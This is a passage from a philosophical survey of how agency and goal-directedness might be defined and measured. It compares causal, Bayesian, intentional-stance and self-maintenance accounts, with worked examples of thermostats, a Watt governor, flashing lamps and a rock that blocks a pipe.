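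It remains unclear whether the tree moves toward higher current because this helps it persist, since in this dish higher current and persistence occur together. An experimenter could try to separate them with a dish in which the strongest current would break the tree apart. If the tree moved there anyway, its persistence would look like a by-product of a tendency toward higher current. But a bacterium might also fail this kind of test by swimming toward a poison that attracts it, so a single failure would not show that a system has no stake in surviving.

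### Agency as internal control

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea treat agency as a matter of degree, set by how far structures inside a system control what it does, and do not look for a sharp line between flame and bacterium. They start from goal-directedness, which they recognise by persistence (returning to a path after a disturbance) and plasticity (finding the path from different starting points). They explain both by larger structures, called fields, that surround and guide smaller things. Gravity guides a rock down a well, and polarised light from the sky guides a dung beetle away from a dung pile. When experimenters fit beetles with shields that hide the sky, the beetles lose their way.

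Agency requires guiding fields inside the system as well. A swimmer caught in a rip current is goal-directed in this broad sense but is not acting. A swimmer who heads out to sea to get away from noisy children is acting, because large patterns of brain activity guide smaller motor centres, which guide the muscles. A rock has almost no such internal levels and so almost no agency. A bacterium has some, and a beetle has more, because its levels are more deeply nested and it has several sets working in parallel.

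Babcock and McShea's account sometimes gives the opposite result from the self-maintenance view. Away from any food gradient, a bacterium runs and tumbles aimlessly. Babcock and McShea expect that Moreno and his co-author Matteo Mossio would not call this agency, because it does nothing to maintain the bacterium. On Babcock and McShea's account, the aimless bacterium has *more* agency than one following a gradient, because nothing outside is directing it. It may also starve, and they accept that more agency is not always better for an organism. But their account implies that a bacterium loses some agency when it swims toward food, which Barandiaran and colleagues treat as a model case of agency.

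The account also implies that many systems have some agency. Babcock and McShea say that A controls B if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B. By that standard, a flame's draught controls the small eddies within it, so the flame should have a little agency, as they say a hurricane does. They do not offer a scale for comparing such cases. They think that having more internal levels makes a high degree of agency likely but does not guarantee it.

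Whether a guiding field adds to a system's agency or reduces it depends on whether the field is inside or outside the system's boundary. Babcock and McShea acknowledge that this boundary is sometimes unclear. For many ant behaviours, for instance, the colony may be the agent and a single ant mainly a part of it. They accept that agency is then uncertain too, and think a theory in which agency comes in degrees can allow for that.

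## The view that agency depends on the observer's frame

Babcock and McShea accept that agency becomes uncertain wherever a system's boundary does, as with an ant and its colony. Abel and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody can say whether any system is an agent without first choosing a frame. The frame fixes where the system ends, which variables describe it, and what counts as pursuing a goal or adapting. They split the conditions in *Defining Agency* into four and argue that each depends on a choice by the observer.

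The boundary between an agent and its environment is the easiest case. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. An observer can treat the stick as part of the person or as part of the world, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, if a learning program processes its observations with a neural network, an observer can draw the boundary around the whole network or around only its last few layers, treating the earlier layers as part of the environment. This choice can even affect which policy is best for the program.

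Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on the causal model used to describe it. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the wall's fall could be called an action, but the energy came from the ball and its operator, whereas a bird flaps its own wings. To draw that distinction formally, an observer has to choose a set of causal variables.

Goals are so easy to attribute that attributing one to a system does not show that it is an agent. One can say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. The observer therefore needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.

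Whether a system adapts also depends on the observer's frame. If a policy gives a fixed output for each input, one observer may see it adapt whenever its output changes, while another sees it follow a rule that never changes. The causal definition faced the same difficulty with the gambler who always pulls the arm that has paid best so far.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they leave a formal proof and a mathematical definition of a frame for later work. Their conclusion is also stronger than their premises. They conclude that *any* measurement of agency is relative to a frame, but claim only that *there are* cases in which two plausible sets of causal variables lead to opposite verdicts, and that *many* systems are adaptive in one frame and not in another. There may still be systems that get the same verdict in every plausible frame. An agent has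 to meet all the conditions at once, so a system that fails one of them in every plausible frame is not an agent, however the observer settles the others.

### One thermometer, three causal graphs

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their causal definition of agency depends on a frame. Adding or removing one variable can change the label that their algorithms give another. Their example has three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its reading is correct.

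| Variables in the graph | Labelled as the decision | Labelled as the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

When the graph includes the blueprint, the thermometer and correctness, an experimenter finds that the designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on a different scale. If the graph leaves out the blueprint, the experimenter finds that a change of scale would lead to a different thermometer, so the thermometer becomes the decision. If the graph leaves out correctness, the experimenter finds that the designer would change the blueprint if the builders read blueprints by a different convention, and concludes that the aim is to get a particular kind of thermometer.

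These results are consistent because the thermometer's mechanism variable means different things in different graphs. It represents how the thermometer depends on the blueprint if the graph includes the blueprint, and what kind of thermometer gets made if it doesn't. In general, if a graph omits the real utility, the variables that directly cause it are labelled as utilities instead, and if a graph omits the real decision, the variables it directly affects are labelled as decisions.

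This relativity is mild, because all three modellers find a decision and something it serves, and each description is true of the same workshop. Kenton and colleagues add that the level of detail can also affect whether the algorithms find an agent at all, which is more serious. But they consider some sets of variables better than others. They advise choosing variables that someone knows how to measure and change, with values that cover every possibility and never overlap. "Correct" and "incorrect" can be the values of one variable, but "correct" and "useful" can't, because something can be both or neither. Nor should a value of one variable rule out a value of another by logic alone.

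### A goal for every system

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) explains in plain language how many systems an observer could describe in terms of beliefs and goals if any beliefs and goals were allowed. Its companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), contains the proofs.

The observer is assumed to know the system's whole policy, including what it would do after inputs it has never received. The observer then invents an environment for the system. This environment takes the system's outputs, returns inputs, and at each step may also produce a "success" that the system cannot detect. The system's supposed goal is to make at least one success as likely as possible. If no other policy would do better in the invented environment, the observer may consistently say that the system believes it is in that environment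 and is trying to succeed, whatever its real environment is.

Every system can be interpreted as an agent that behaves optimally in at least one environment. In what McGregor and colleagues call the "doom" environment, success is impossible, so all policies are equally good and even a system that acts at random behaves optimally. We can't use this interpretation to predict what the system will do.

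A stricter test is whether some environment makes the system's policy the *only* best one, so that the supposed beliefs and goal completely determine its behaviour. McGregor and colleagues prove that such an environment exists for every deterministic policy and for no other. Their construction works even for a lamp that alternates between red and green flashes forever, an example not taken from the papers. Each flash brings success with probability ¾ as long as the lamp has kept to its pattern. After the first wrong colour, the lamp enters the doom environment and can never succeed again.

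A lamp that keeps to the pattern forever is certain to succeed eventually. One that first shows the wrong colour at its third flash has had three chances, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (¼)³, or about 0.984. An earlier mistake lowers the probability more and a later one less, but any mistake leaves it below 1, so alternating red and green is the only best policy. The ¾ could be replaced by any other number strictly between 0 and 1. If it were 1, the first flash would be sure to succeed, nothing the lamp did afterwards would matter, and other patterns would be just as good.

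An observer can therefore say that the lamp wants to succeed and believes it will lose any chance of success if it ever departs from the pattern red, green, red, green. This description is consistent and predicts every flash, but it is useless because anyone writing down the lamp's supposed belief must already know the pattern.

To prove the result for random systems, suppose that another lamp chooses each colour by tossing a coin. Its behaviour is a mixture of fixed sequences, so its chance of success in any environment is the average of theirs. At least one of those sequences must do as well as the average, so the coin-tossing lamp is never the only best policy.

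McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for the hope of detecting agents by some special way they behave, a remark they direct at Orseau and colleagues in particular. The result rules out any test that checks only whether *some* goal fits. Orseau and colleagues' priors partly protect their test, because the lamp's goal, like those built with Armstrong and Mindermann's recipe, is no shorter to describe than the rule it copies.

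The papers have nothing equivalent to such a prior. McGregor and colleagues say that their framework lacks a crucial element of Dennett's view, because it gives no way to tell which of the permissible beliefs and goals are better or more natural for a given system. They suspect that the answer lies in the limits on what real systems can remember and compute.

Their own example of such a limit is a driver on a motorway with endless identical exits, who wants to take the second exit but cannot remember passing the first. A driver who always continues never leaves the motorway, and one who always exits takes the first exit. If the driver continues with probability p at every exit, the chance of success is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of one in four at p = ½. A random policy can therefore be the single best one for drivers with no memory. But limiting the system in this way only adds to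 the systems that a goal can specify. The flashing lamp's policy was the best of all policies, so it is still the best in any smaller group that includes it. Limits on the system are therefore not enough to rule out contrived goals, and some limit on the beliefs and goals that observers may attribute seems necessary as well.

Another example shows how closely beliefs and goals depend on each other. Suppose that a system needs to succeed only once in two moves. Its first move succeeds with probability 0.9 and takes it to room X, and otherwise fails and takes it to room Y. The rooms look the same. In X, move A would bring a second success, while in Y only move B brings success. The system should choose B, even though it is nine times more likely to be in X, because if it is in X, it has already succeeded and its next move makes no difference. Someone who watched only the second move might conclude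 that the system is sure it is in Y, while someone who knew that one success is enough would explain the same move by attributing quite different beliefs to it.

### Checking beliefs against internal states

McGregor and colleagues look only at behaviour. A stricter approach also tests whether the system's internal states change as beliefs should. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) assign each internal state a belief about some hidden variable, meaning a probability for each value the variable could take. The assignment is consistent if, whenever an input moves the system to a new state, the new state's belief is the old state's belief updated on that input by Bayes' rule.

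One of their examples is a counter that records only the difference between the number of times it has received each of two inputs. Call the inputs heads and tails, and suppose that a coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at first. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. A count of +3 then stands for odds of 8 to 1, and the counter's movements agree exactly with Bayes' rule. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

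The counter's behaviour is equally consistent with another interpretation, in which the coin lands heads either three quarters or one quarter of the time. The same count then represents odds of 27 to 1. Nothing inside the counter favours one interpretation over the other. Virgo and colleagues accept this, but leave open whether wider facts, such as what a designer intended or what evolution selected for, could be used to choose between consistent interpretations.

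The beliefs also need not be true. There may be no coin, and the inputs could come from passing traffic. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) even allows for states with "absurd" beliefs, according to which the environment is in none of its possible states.

Still, an interpretation can fail this test. A real counter has a highest number, perhaps 99. If it receives another head at 99, it stays there although the odds should double, so the coin interpretation is no longer consistent. The test is also very sensitive to noise. Every machine has a trivial interpretation with nothing to learn, but a machine with finitely many states has a non-trivial one only if some of its transitions are impossible. If an input could move the machine from its present state to any other or leave it there, all of those states would have to represent the same updated belief, and the machine would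 never learn anything. This holds however unlikely the jumps are, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of jumping to each state would rule out a non-trivial interpretation. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar tests could be devised for approximate reasoning, which would suit real systems better.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals and actions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem of choosing actions to earn future rewards without seeing the full state of the world. A system passes their test if its states can consistently stand for beliefs about the hidden part of such a problem, and if its output in each state is the best action given those beliefs. Their example is a machine whose state is a number between 0 and 1. It gives one output when the number is below 0.1188 and another otherwise. They built the machine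 from the known solution to a problem Edward Sondik published in 1978, so it shows that such machines exist but not that any natural system is one.

Unlike Orseau and colleagues, Biehl and Virgo assume that the observer already knows how the system works physically and so doesn't need an interpretation to predict it. They ask whether its states can also be given a meaning. Their test still admits trivial cases. If the invented problem has only one hidden state and always gives the same reward, there is nothing to learn and every action is best, so every machine of the kind they consider passes. This follows from their definition, but they do not discuss it. Their use of the word "agent" for a system together with an interpretation, rather than for the system alone, is therefore fitting.

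### Does every frame give an equally good answer?

Rajcic and Søgaard hold that several interpretations of a system can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context, so a measure such as MEG shows only how a system relates to the model someone has chosen for it. One of their examples replaces the mouse's cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so random movement reaches the hole as well as any other movement. Whether the mouse counts as directed towards the hole depends on the details of the model, such as whether the utility function also accounts for the route.

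Rajcic and Søgaard put most weight on how finely to specify a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, perhaps even cream cheese, and a tennis player might want to win or to win in under an hour. Many of these questions are less hopeless than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest, because experiments can answer them. For example, someone can swap the cheese and see what the mouse does. But there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested, so experiments can narrow down the goal without ever reducing it to a single one.

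Rajcic and Søgaard's objection to looking for goals inside a system includes an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. This classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The result is a good reason to distrust this method of detection, but a weak reason to deny that there was a fact to detect, because the experimenters knew which task each network had learned and could probably have told the two groups apart by giving them some data to classify.

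Even if agency depends on a frame, it does not follow that every claim about agency is equally correct. Velocity also depends on a frame. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 metres per second has a velocity of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Neither figure is more correct, but 5 is wrong in both frames. In everyday physics, adding 30 converts the first figure into the second, and some quantities, such as how fast the passenger is approaching the next carriage, are the same in both frames.

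Like velocity, the mouse's MEG is a definite number once the observer has fixed a graph, a utility function and a set of inputs, and anyone who calculates a different number has made a mistake. Unlike with velocity, nobody has a general rule for converting a verdict in one frame into a verdict in another, and nobody could write one without a definition of a frame. There are only a few partial rules. Rescaling the utility function doesn't change MEG, and Jørgensen and colleagues proved when a coarse causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one.

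The comparison with motion fails, and this counts against the sceptics. Physicists have strong grounds for treating steadily moving frames as equally good, since the laws of motion are the same in all of them. Abel and colleagues call the observer's commitments "arbitrary", but they give no comparable reason to think that all frames for agency are equally good. Having to choose a frame does not show that every choice is equally good. They themselves ask how to choose a frame, and say it is unclear which principles are defensible.

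One principle, taken from Dennett, is to prefer frames that predict or explain more. This excludes the frame in which the flashing lamp fears eternal failure, for the same reason that Dennett dismissed the idea that a lectern has beliefs. But predictive power alone cannot settle which frame to use, because an observer still has to decide what to predict. Someone interested in the lamp's colours and someone interested in its temperature may prefer different frames without either being wrong. Two people who both want to predict the colours, however, can compare their results.

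Other principles apply to particular parts of the frame. Kenton and colleagues advise using only variables that someone can measure and change. For goals, Abel and colleagues mention a preference for simple ones and the principle of maximum entropy, on which MEG relies. For the boundary, they mention a cut through a graph of the system's connections, or a Markov blanket, a set of variables that carries all the statistical dependence between the inside and the outside. Barandiaran and colleagues would let the system draw the boundary, as a cell does when it makes its membrane, though an observer still has to decide that membranes matter.

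These principles can conflict, and nobody has ranked them. A cautious observer could instead try every frame that meets the basic requirements and trust only the conclusions that hold in all of them. For the thermometer, the observer could then conclude that somebody designed it to serve a purpose, but not that the blueprint is the decision.

If agency depends on the observer's frame, the way people classify things is relevant evidence. It can show which frames people use without thinking, though not whether those frames are good. Viewers of Heider and Simmel's film described its animated objects as having desires and intentions. They were mistaken if the boundary is drawn around the objects alone, but closer to the truth if it includes the film's makers, who designed the movements.

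Orseau and colleagues' triangle would make a sharper test. An experimenter could show people its routes, ask whether it was pursuing something or following a rule, and compare their answers with the two models' predictions. The calculation favoured "device" for the route on which the triangle turns at every wall. If most people instead saw a wish to avoid walls, they would be using a different frame from the formal observer's, probably because people consider more goals than the four balloons.

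## The thermostat and whether a designer's goal counts

A simple thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting, and switches a heater on if the room is too cold and off if it is too warm. According to Orseau and colleagues, Dennett considered it the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. They describe the thermostat as on a "knife edge", because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting".

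In *True Believers*, Dennett was prepared, half in jest, to credit the thermostat with about six beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if connected to other equipment, so nothing inside it is specific to heat or boilers. Its "belief" is about a particular boiler only because someone connected it to that boiler. Its goal likewise comes from the people who built the thermostat, connected it and chose the setting.

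### Twenty readings

Suppose an observer records a thermostat responding correctly to 20 readings, ten when the room is too cold and ten when it is too warm. Orseau and colleagues did not work through this case, but their formulas apply to it directly. The kind of device mixture they used in the gridworld treats "cold" and "warm" as separate contexts, each with its own unknown probability of switching the heater on. The mixture assigns a probability of 1/11 to ten identical responses in one context, and therefore 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121 to the whole record.

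For the agent mixture, suppose the observer considers three goals: keeping the room near the setting, making it as hot as possible and making it as cold as possible. All 20 of the thermostat's responses fit the first goal, which has a probability of 1/21 under that goal. The other two goals each fit only half the responses and contribute almost nothing. The average over the three goals is about 1/63, so P(agent) is 121 ÷ (121 + 63), or about 0.66.

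| Record | Goals considered | Device mixture | Agent mixture | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 readings, no errors | 3 | 1/121 | 1/63 | 0.66 |
| 20 readings, no errors | 10 | 1/121 | 1/210 | 0.37 |
| 200 readings, no errors | 3 | 1/10,201 | 1/603 | 0.94 |
| 200 readings, no errors | 10 | 1/10,201 | 1/2,010 | 0.84 |
| 20 readings, heater stuck on at three warm ones | 3 | 1/14,520 | 1/70,000 | 0.17 |

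The rows with ten goals assume that none of the extra goals comes close to fitting the record. The result also depends on leaving out the goal of keeping the room *away* from the setting. As with the mouse that always fled the cheese, a goal that the thermostat always defeats fits the record as well as one that it always achieves. If this goal replaced "as cold as possible" on the list of three, P(agent) would rise from 0.66 to 0.79.

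Longer records favour "agent" even though the thermostat does nothing new. With n readings split evenly and G goals, the odds on "agent" are (n/2 + 1)² ÷ [G × (n + 1)]. For a long record this is roughly n ÷ (4G), so doubling the record about doubles the odds. With ten goals, "agent" becomes more probable than "device" after about 37 readings. As with the mouse, "agent" gains because the device model has one more unknown error rate.

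An observer could remove the drift by considering only four rules (always on, always off, on when cold, on when warm), with one error rate for both contexts. The device mixture would then be about 1/42 after 20 readings and 1/402 after 200. With three goals, P(agent) would be 0.40 in both cases and would stay there however long the observer watched.

Separate error rates are sometimes the better assumption. In the last row of the table, a faulty relay leaves the heater on at three of the ten warm readings, and P(agent) falls to 0.17. All the errors are of one kind, a pattern the device model can represent because it has two error rates, while the agent model has only one. The thermostat is a borderline case, since reasonable choices about errors and candidate goals can change the result in either direction.

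### The same score as the mouse

The thermostat fits the causal graph that MacDermott and colleagues drew for the mouse and the cheese. Whether the room is too cold or too warm corresponds to the cheese's position, whether the heater is on or off corresponds to the mouse's movement, and whether the temperature moves toward the setting corresponds to whether the mouse gets the cheese. If cold and warm readings are equally common, a thermostat that never errs has a MEG of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the same as a mouse that always gets its cheese. The graph includes no other differences between mice and thermostats, so none can affect the score.

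A broken thermostat can also score well. Suppose the heater is stuck on in a house where nine readings in ten are cold. It is in the correct state 90% of the time, even though it doesn't respond to anything. Its MEG is 0.37 nats, about twice the 0.19 of the mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. MEG therefore counts accidental success, like that of the rock in the pipe, as goal-directedness.

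If someone replaces the heater with a cooler and leaves the wiring alone, the thermostat cools the room when it is cold and does nothing when it is warm, so it always does the wrong thing. Its MEG is still 0.69 nats, like that of the mouse that always runs away from the cheese, though the signed version would be −0.69.

If the experimenter alternates between the heater and the cooler and adds "which machine is connected" to the graph as an input, the thermostat's MEG falls to zero, because it acts correctly only half the time, as a random controller would. A controller that adjusted to the connected machine could still reach 0.69. In this example, measuring MEG under interventions, as MacDermott and colleagues suggested, would distinguish the two controllers.

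Data of this kind would also resolve the thermostat's borderline result in Orseau and colleagues' test. With ten cold and ten warm readings from each machine, 40 in all, the goal of staying near the setting fits 20 responses, no better than chance. The other two goals also fit 20. The device rule still fits all 40, and the odds are about 13 billion to 1 in favour of "device".

An observer could avoid this result by saying that the thermostat wants the right temperature but believes it is still connected to a heater. Orseau and colleagues' general definition allows an agent to have an imperfect model of its environment. With that belief included, the goal again fits every response and P(agent) returns to 0.78. But no amount of cold air will ever change this belief, so the observer should give it a low prior.

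### A cooler in place of the heater

Kenton and colleagues apply the same swap to the thermostat. An existing thermostat will not adapt when its heater starts to cool the room, so by their definition it is not an agent. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The paper treats most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. The finished policy generally is not an agent, because it is fixed once training ends.

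The causal definition is much further from Orseau and colleagues' view on AlphaGo than on the thermostat. AlphaGo's neural network was one of their best examples of a system suited to the intentional stance. If someone changed the rules of Go, the finished network would keep playing by the old ones, so under the causal definition neither it nor the thermostat is an agent.

Thermostats compensate for some changes, such as a switch to a less powerful heater. Suppose a house loses 100 watts for each degree it is warmer than the outside air, the outside air is at 5 °C, and the thermostat is set to 20 °C. The house needs 1,500 watts on average, so the thermostat would run a 3,000-watt heater half the time or a 2,000-watt heater three quarters of the time. Kenton and colleagues don't count this as adaptation, because the rule that connects readings to outputs stays the same.

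That answer depends on keeping the readings in the graph. If an observer leaves them out and treats the proportion of time that the heater is on as the policy, the policy responds to the heater's power. The response disappears if the heat goes straight outdoors, because the room then stays at 5 °C and the heater runs all the time whatever its power. The thermostat therefore passes both of Kenton and colleagues' checks, as the grain of sand on the shaking tray did. In this description it also responds to the cooler, by running it constantly. That is the worst possible response for someone who wants the room at 20 °C, so Jørgensen and colleagues' stricter definition, which requires a rational response, would not count the thermostat as an agent with that goal.

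### Agency inherited from a designer

In the online discussion of the work by Kenton and colleagues, Tom Everitt extended the idea of a creation process when he answered Ryan Carey's questions about the reflex and the ant. A spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so in his view it reflects "an agentic decision by evolution", much as a thermostat "inherits its agency" from its designers.

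He then suggested a separate category of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves and do not just inherit agency from evolution, design or training. He thought the ant probably would not quite qualify but a human would, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He described these thoughts as half-developed.

If the idea that objects inherit agency from their designers is applied loosely, almost everything people make has agency. A carpenter's hammer would qualify because it would have a different head if nails were made of glass. A rock that a plumber uses to block a pipe would qualify because the plumber would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe, but an identical rock that rolled into an identical pipe would not. Kneecaps and eggshells would inherit agency from evolution as readily as reflexes would.

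Everitt's answer also treats evolution as an agent, and evolution may well pass Kenton and colleagues' two checks. If a reflex began to have different effects, natural selection would favour a different reflex, and if reflexes made no difference to survival or reproduction, selection would stop responding to their effects. But the grain of sand passes for a similar reason, so anyone who counts evolution as an agent on these grounds needs another reason to exclude the sand.

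On a narrower reading, the maker's agency does not pass to the thermostat. Kenton and colleagues apply the word "agent" to the thermostat together with its creation process, and a hammer together with its maker is an agent simply because the maker is. The thermostat is then evidence of an agent somewhere else, which is no reason to call the thermostat itself an agent. Kenton and colleagues recommend including the creation process because this evidence can still help someone find out what goals have shaped a machine.

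One could also limit inherited agency to artefacts that act on the quantity they measure. This would exclude hammers, the plumber's rock and the thermometer, which Kenton and colleagues' algorithms label as a decision when the graph omits its blueprint. The thermostat would still qualify, but so would the float valve that refills a toilet cistern, and "inherited agency" would then mean little more than feedback that somebody designed.

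Dennett's essay suggests a different way for a goal to become a machine's own. He imagines giving the thermostat an eye to recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It would also choose its fuel, buy from the cheapest supplier and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes the machine harder to use for anything except heating a room, until its internal states have, in practice, only one interpretation. The machine would then begin to satisfy the unity condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, because no single mechanism would explain all its ways of keeping people warm. A designer would still have given the machine its goal, but nobody could change that goal just by reconnecting two wires.

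Those who hold that an agent must maintain itself would not count an ordinary thermostat as one. By the conditions in *Defining Agency*, it is not an individual, because its parts neither make nor sustain one another, and it has no norm of its own, because a cold room does it no harm. It may count as the source of its interaction with the room, because it changes the conditions under which the room gains heat. Under Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling test, the thermostat's information about the room would have no value, because the thermostat lasts just as long when the room is too cold.

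The scrambling test would give a different result for a thermostat in a polar hut if the thermostat's circuits cracked when the hut froze. Keeping the hut warm would then keep the thermostat working, so its information would be valuable. But people still made its parts and chose its setting. A system's existence can therefore depend on a goal that someone else gave it, and Barandiaran and colleagues would still not call such a system an agent.

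### The Watt governor

The Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine, resembles a thermostat but has no electrical parts. The engine spins a vertical shaft with two heavy balls on hinged arms. As the shaft speeds up, the balls swing outward and the arms rise, which closes a valve and reduces the flow of steam. As the shaft slows, the arms fall and the valve opens again. The philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor in the 1990s to argue that a system can control something well without representing or computing anything.

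Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, showed that an observer can nevertheless describe the governor as making inferences. They used active inference, a theory in which perception and action both reduce the error in a system's predictions. The observer first writes down a generative model, meaning a statistical account of how the system's sensory input arises:

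ψ = x + z

x′ = −α(x − ψ₀) + w

Here ψ is the angle of the arms, which the governor supposedly senses, and x is a hidden state of the engine that produces it. ψ₀ is the angle at which the system settles, x′ is the rate at which x changes, α is how quickly x returns to ψ₀, and z and w are random noise. If α is very large, the governor's supposed estimate of x goes to ψ₀ almost at once. Only action can then reduce the prediction error, and the action a changes at the rate

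da/dt ≈ −(∂ψ/∂a) × π × (ψ − ψ₀)

where π is the precision of the sensing and ∂ψ/∂a is the effect of the action on the angle. An engineer's equation for the engine near its steady speed is

d(speed)/dt = −sin ψ₀ × (k/I) × (ψ − ψ₀)

where I is the flywheel's moment of inertia and k relates the position of the arms to the engine's torque. The two equations are the same if π equals k/I and ∂ψ/∂a equals sin ψ₀, and Baltieri and colleagues chose those values to make them match.

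They treat the noise and the value of α as part of the observer's description and call it a category mistake to look for them inside the machine, so they do not conclude that governors make inferences. They suggest that virtually any system can be described this way, which limits how much such a description explains. They add that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment, and mention the asymmetry condition in *Defining Agency* as a possible way to decide which is the agent.

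In their equations, the governor's apparent goal also depends on the engine's load. The steady speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the load, so doubling the load lowers that speed by about 29% in this simplified model. ψ₀ also changes with the load, so if ψ₀ is what the governor expects or wants, attaching heavier machinery to the engine changes that too. The owner probably wanted a constant speed, which the governor only roughly provides.

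*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes between *having* a model of the environment and *being* one from an observer's point of view, and puts the governor in the second group. We have good reason to say that a system has a model if that hypothesis leads to new, testable predictions. One such prediction is that a governor with a model of its valve would cope if someone reversed the linkage, so that rising arms opened the valve. A real governor would let the engine run faster and faster. The derivation by Baltieri and colleagues doesn't account for this reversal either, because it assumes that ∂ψ/∂a is positive. The sign of the action's effect is built into both the governor and the thermostat, so both fail the causal test on their own.

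### A controller that learns which way its machine works

An engineer could build a controller that learns whether its machine heats or cools the room. It could record whether the room warmed or cooled after each of the last ten times it switched the machine on, and reverse its rule when more than half of those records contradict it. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the controller would make a cold room colder six times before reversing its rule. It would then run the machine only when the room was too warm.

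This controller passes the causal test even when its designers are left out, because its policy responds to how the machine affects the temperature. If the experimenter sends the machine's air outdoors, so that running it makes no difference to the room, swapping the heater for the cooler no longer affects the policy. Kenton and colleagues do not discuss such a controller, but it works much like the gambler in their appendix and raises the same difficulty. An observer could say that it has always followed one fixed rule, "act on the last ten records".

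Even if the controller is an agent, it may not have its designers' goal. If sunlight makes its sensor read three degrees too high, the controller will keep the room three degrees too cold, and its records will show no problem. The designers would move the sensor if they knew. The controller adapts to achieve a particular reading, while its designers wanted a comfortable room, and the two goals agree only while the sensor is accurate.

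### What would settle the disagreement

Everyone agrees on what a thermostat does when its heater is replaced with a cooler, so repeating the experiment will not settle whether the designer's goal counts. Suppose a metal strip in a scrap heap happens to bend with the heat and switch a current on and off, which keeps a small cavity at about 20 °C. An engineer then builds an identical controller on purpose. The prediction-based criteria must give both controllers the same result if the observer uses the same frame and priors, but if agency can be inherited from a designer, only the engineer's controller has any.

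Knowing the history does help with some predictions. The two controllers will behave identically for the next hour, but if the strips break, only the engineer's is likely to be working again next week. An observer could therefore collect several years of records from a house, including breakdowns and new heaters, and check when the goal "keep the room at 20 °C" predicts the temperature better than the thermostat's rule does. If that happens only after someone has intervened, the goal belongs to the household, and the thermostat is one means of achieving it. If the temperature also recovers from a breakdown when nobody has touched the equipment, that is a reason to attribute the goal to the controller itself. The answer is known for thermostats and governors, but it may not be for a more complicated machine.

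Besides gathering evidence about a system, anyone applying Everitt's category of proper agents has to decide which changes the system must adapt to, how long it has to adapt, and which of its parts make up its policy. The controller that learns from its last ten records is a proper agent only if it gets at least six attempts and those records count as part of its policy.

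## Stones, light rays and settling water: whether following a minimum principle is pursuing a goal

Nobody designed a falling stone, so no designer gave it a goal. Any evidence that it pursues one must come from what it does or, under the causal criterion, from what it would do if its behaviour had different effects.

Orseau and colleagues treat the stone as an easy case. An observer who says that it wants to reach the ground must still explain why it follows a parabola and not some other route down, while Newton's laws give the whole path. Suppose the stone leaves a 20-metre cliff horizontally at 10 metres per second. Ignoring air resistance, it lands 20.2 metres out. If the observer divides the ground below into 40 strips, each a metre wide, the goal fits all of them equally well and leaves ln 40, or 3.7 nats, of surprise about the landing place. Newton's laws leave none. (These figures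 are not in the paper.)

### The rock that fits the pipe

The causal test excludes the rock in the pipe, but Kenton and colleagues warned that Orseau and colleagues' test may let it in.

Whether the formulas count the rock as an agent depends on the list of goals. Suppose that rocks come in eight sizes and only one blocks the pipe, since smaller rocks let water past and larger ones don't go in. For a single observation, the goal "block this pipe", with an unknown error rate, gives the right size a probability of 1/2. A device mixture with no preference among sizes gives it 1/8. If the observer chooses this goal after looking at the pipe and lists no others, P(agent) is 0.8. If the list instead contains eight goals, one for each width of pipe that a rock might fit, the agent mixture also gives 1/8, and P(agent) drops to 0.5.

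MEG has no such safeguard. If the rock's size is the decision and the flow of water is the target, the rock has made the only best choice out of eight, so its score is ln 8, or 2.08 nats. The mouse that always gets its cheese scores 0.69. (This calculation is not in the paper by MacDermott and colleagues.)

The rock's score is three times the mouse's because picking one size out of eight rules out as many alternatives as three choices between left and right. If the observer distinguished 1,000 sizes and only one was best, the same rock in the same pipe would score 6.9 nats. Dividing each score by its maximum would correct for the number of options, but both the rock and the mouse would then score 1, so the rock would still look perfectly goal-directed.

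A score of 2.08 nats is evidence of 8 to 1 against the rock's size having been chosen at random, but it doesn't necessarily show that the rock was pursuing a goal. A plumber may have chosen the size, or a stream may have carried thousands of rocks to the pipe, where the small ones passed through, the large ones rolled by and one of the right size stuck. In the stream's case, the score is high because the observer measured only the rock that stuck. If all eight sizes were equally common and the observer measured every rock that arrived, MEG would be zero.

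### A light ray between two points

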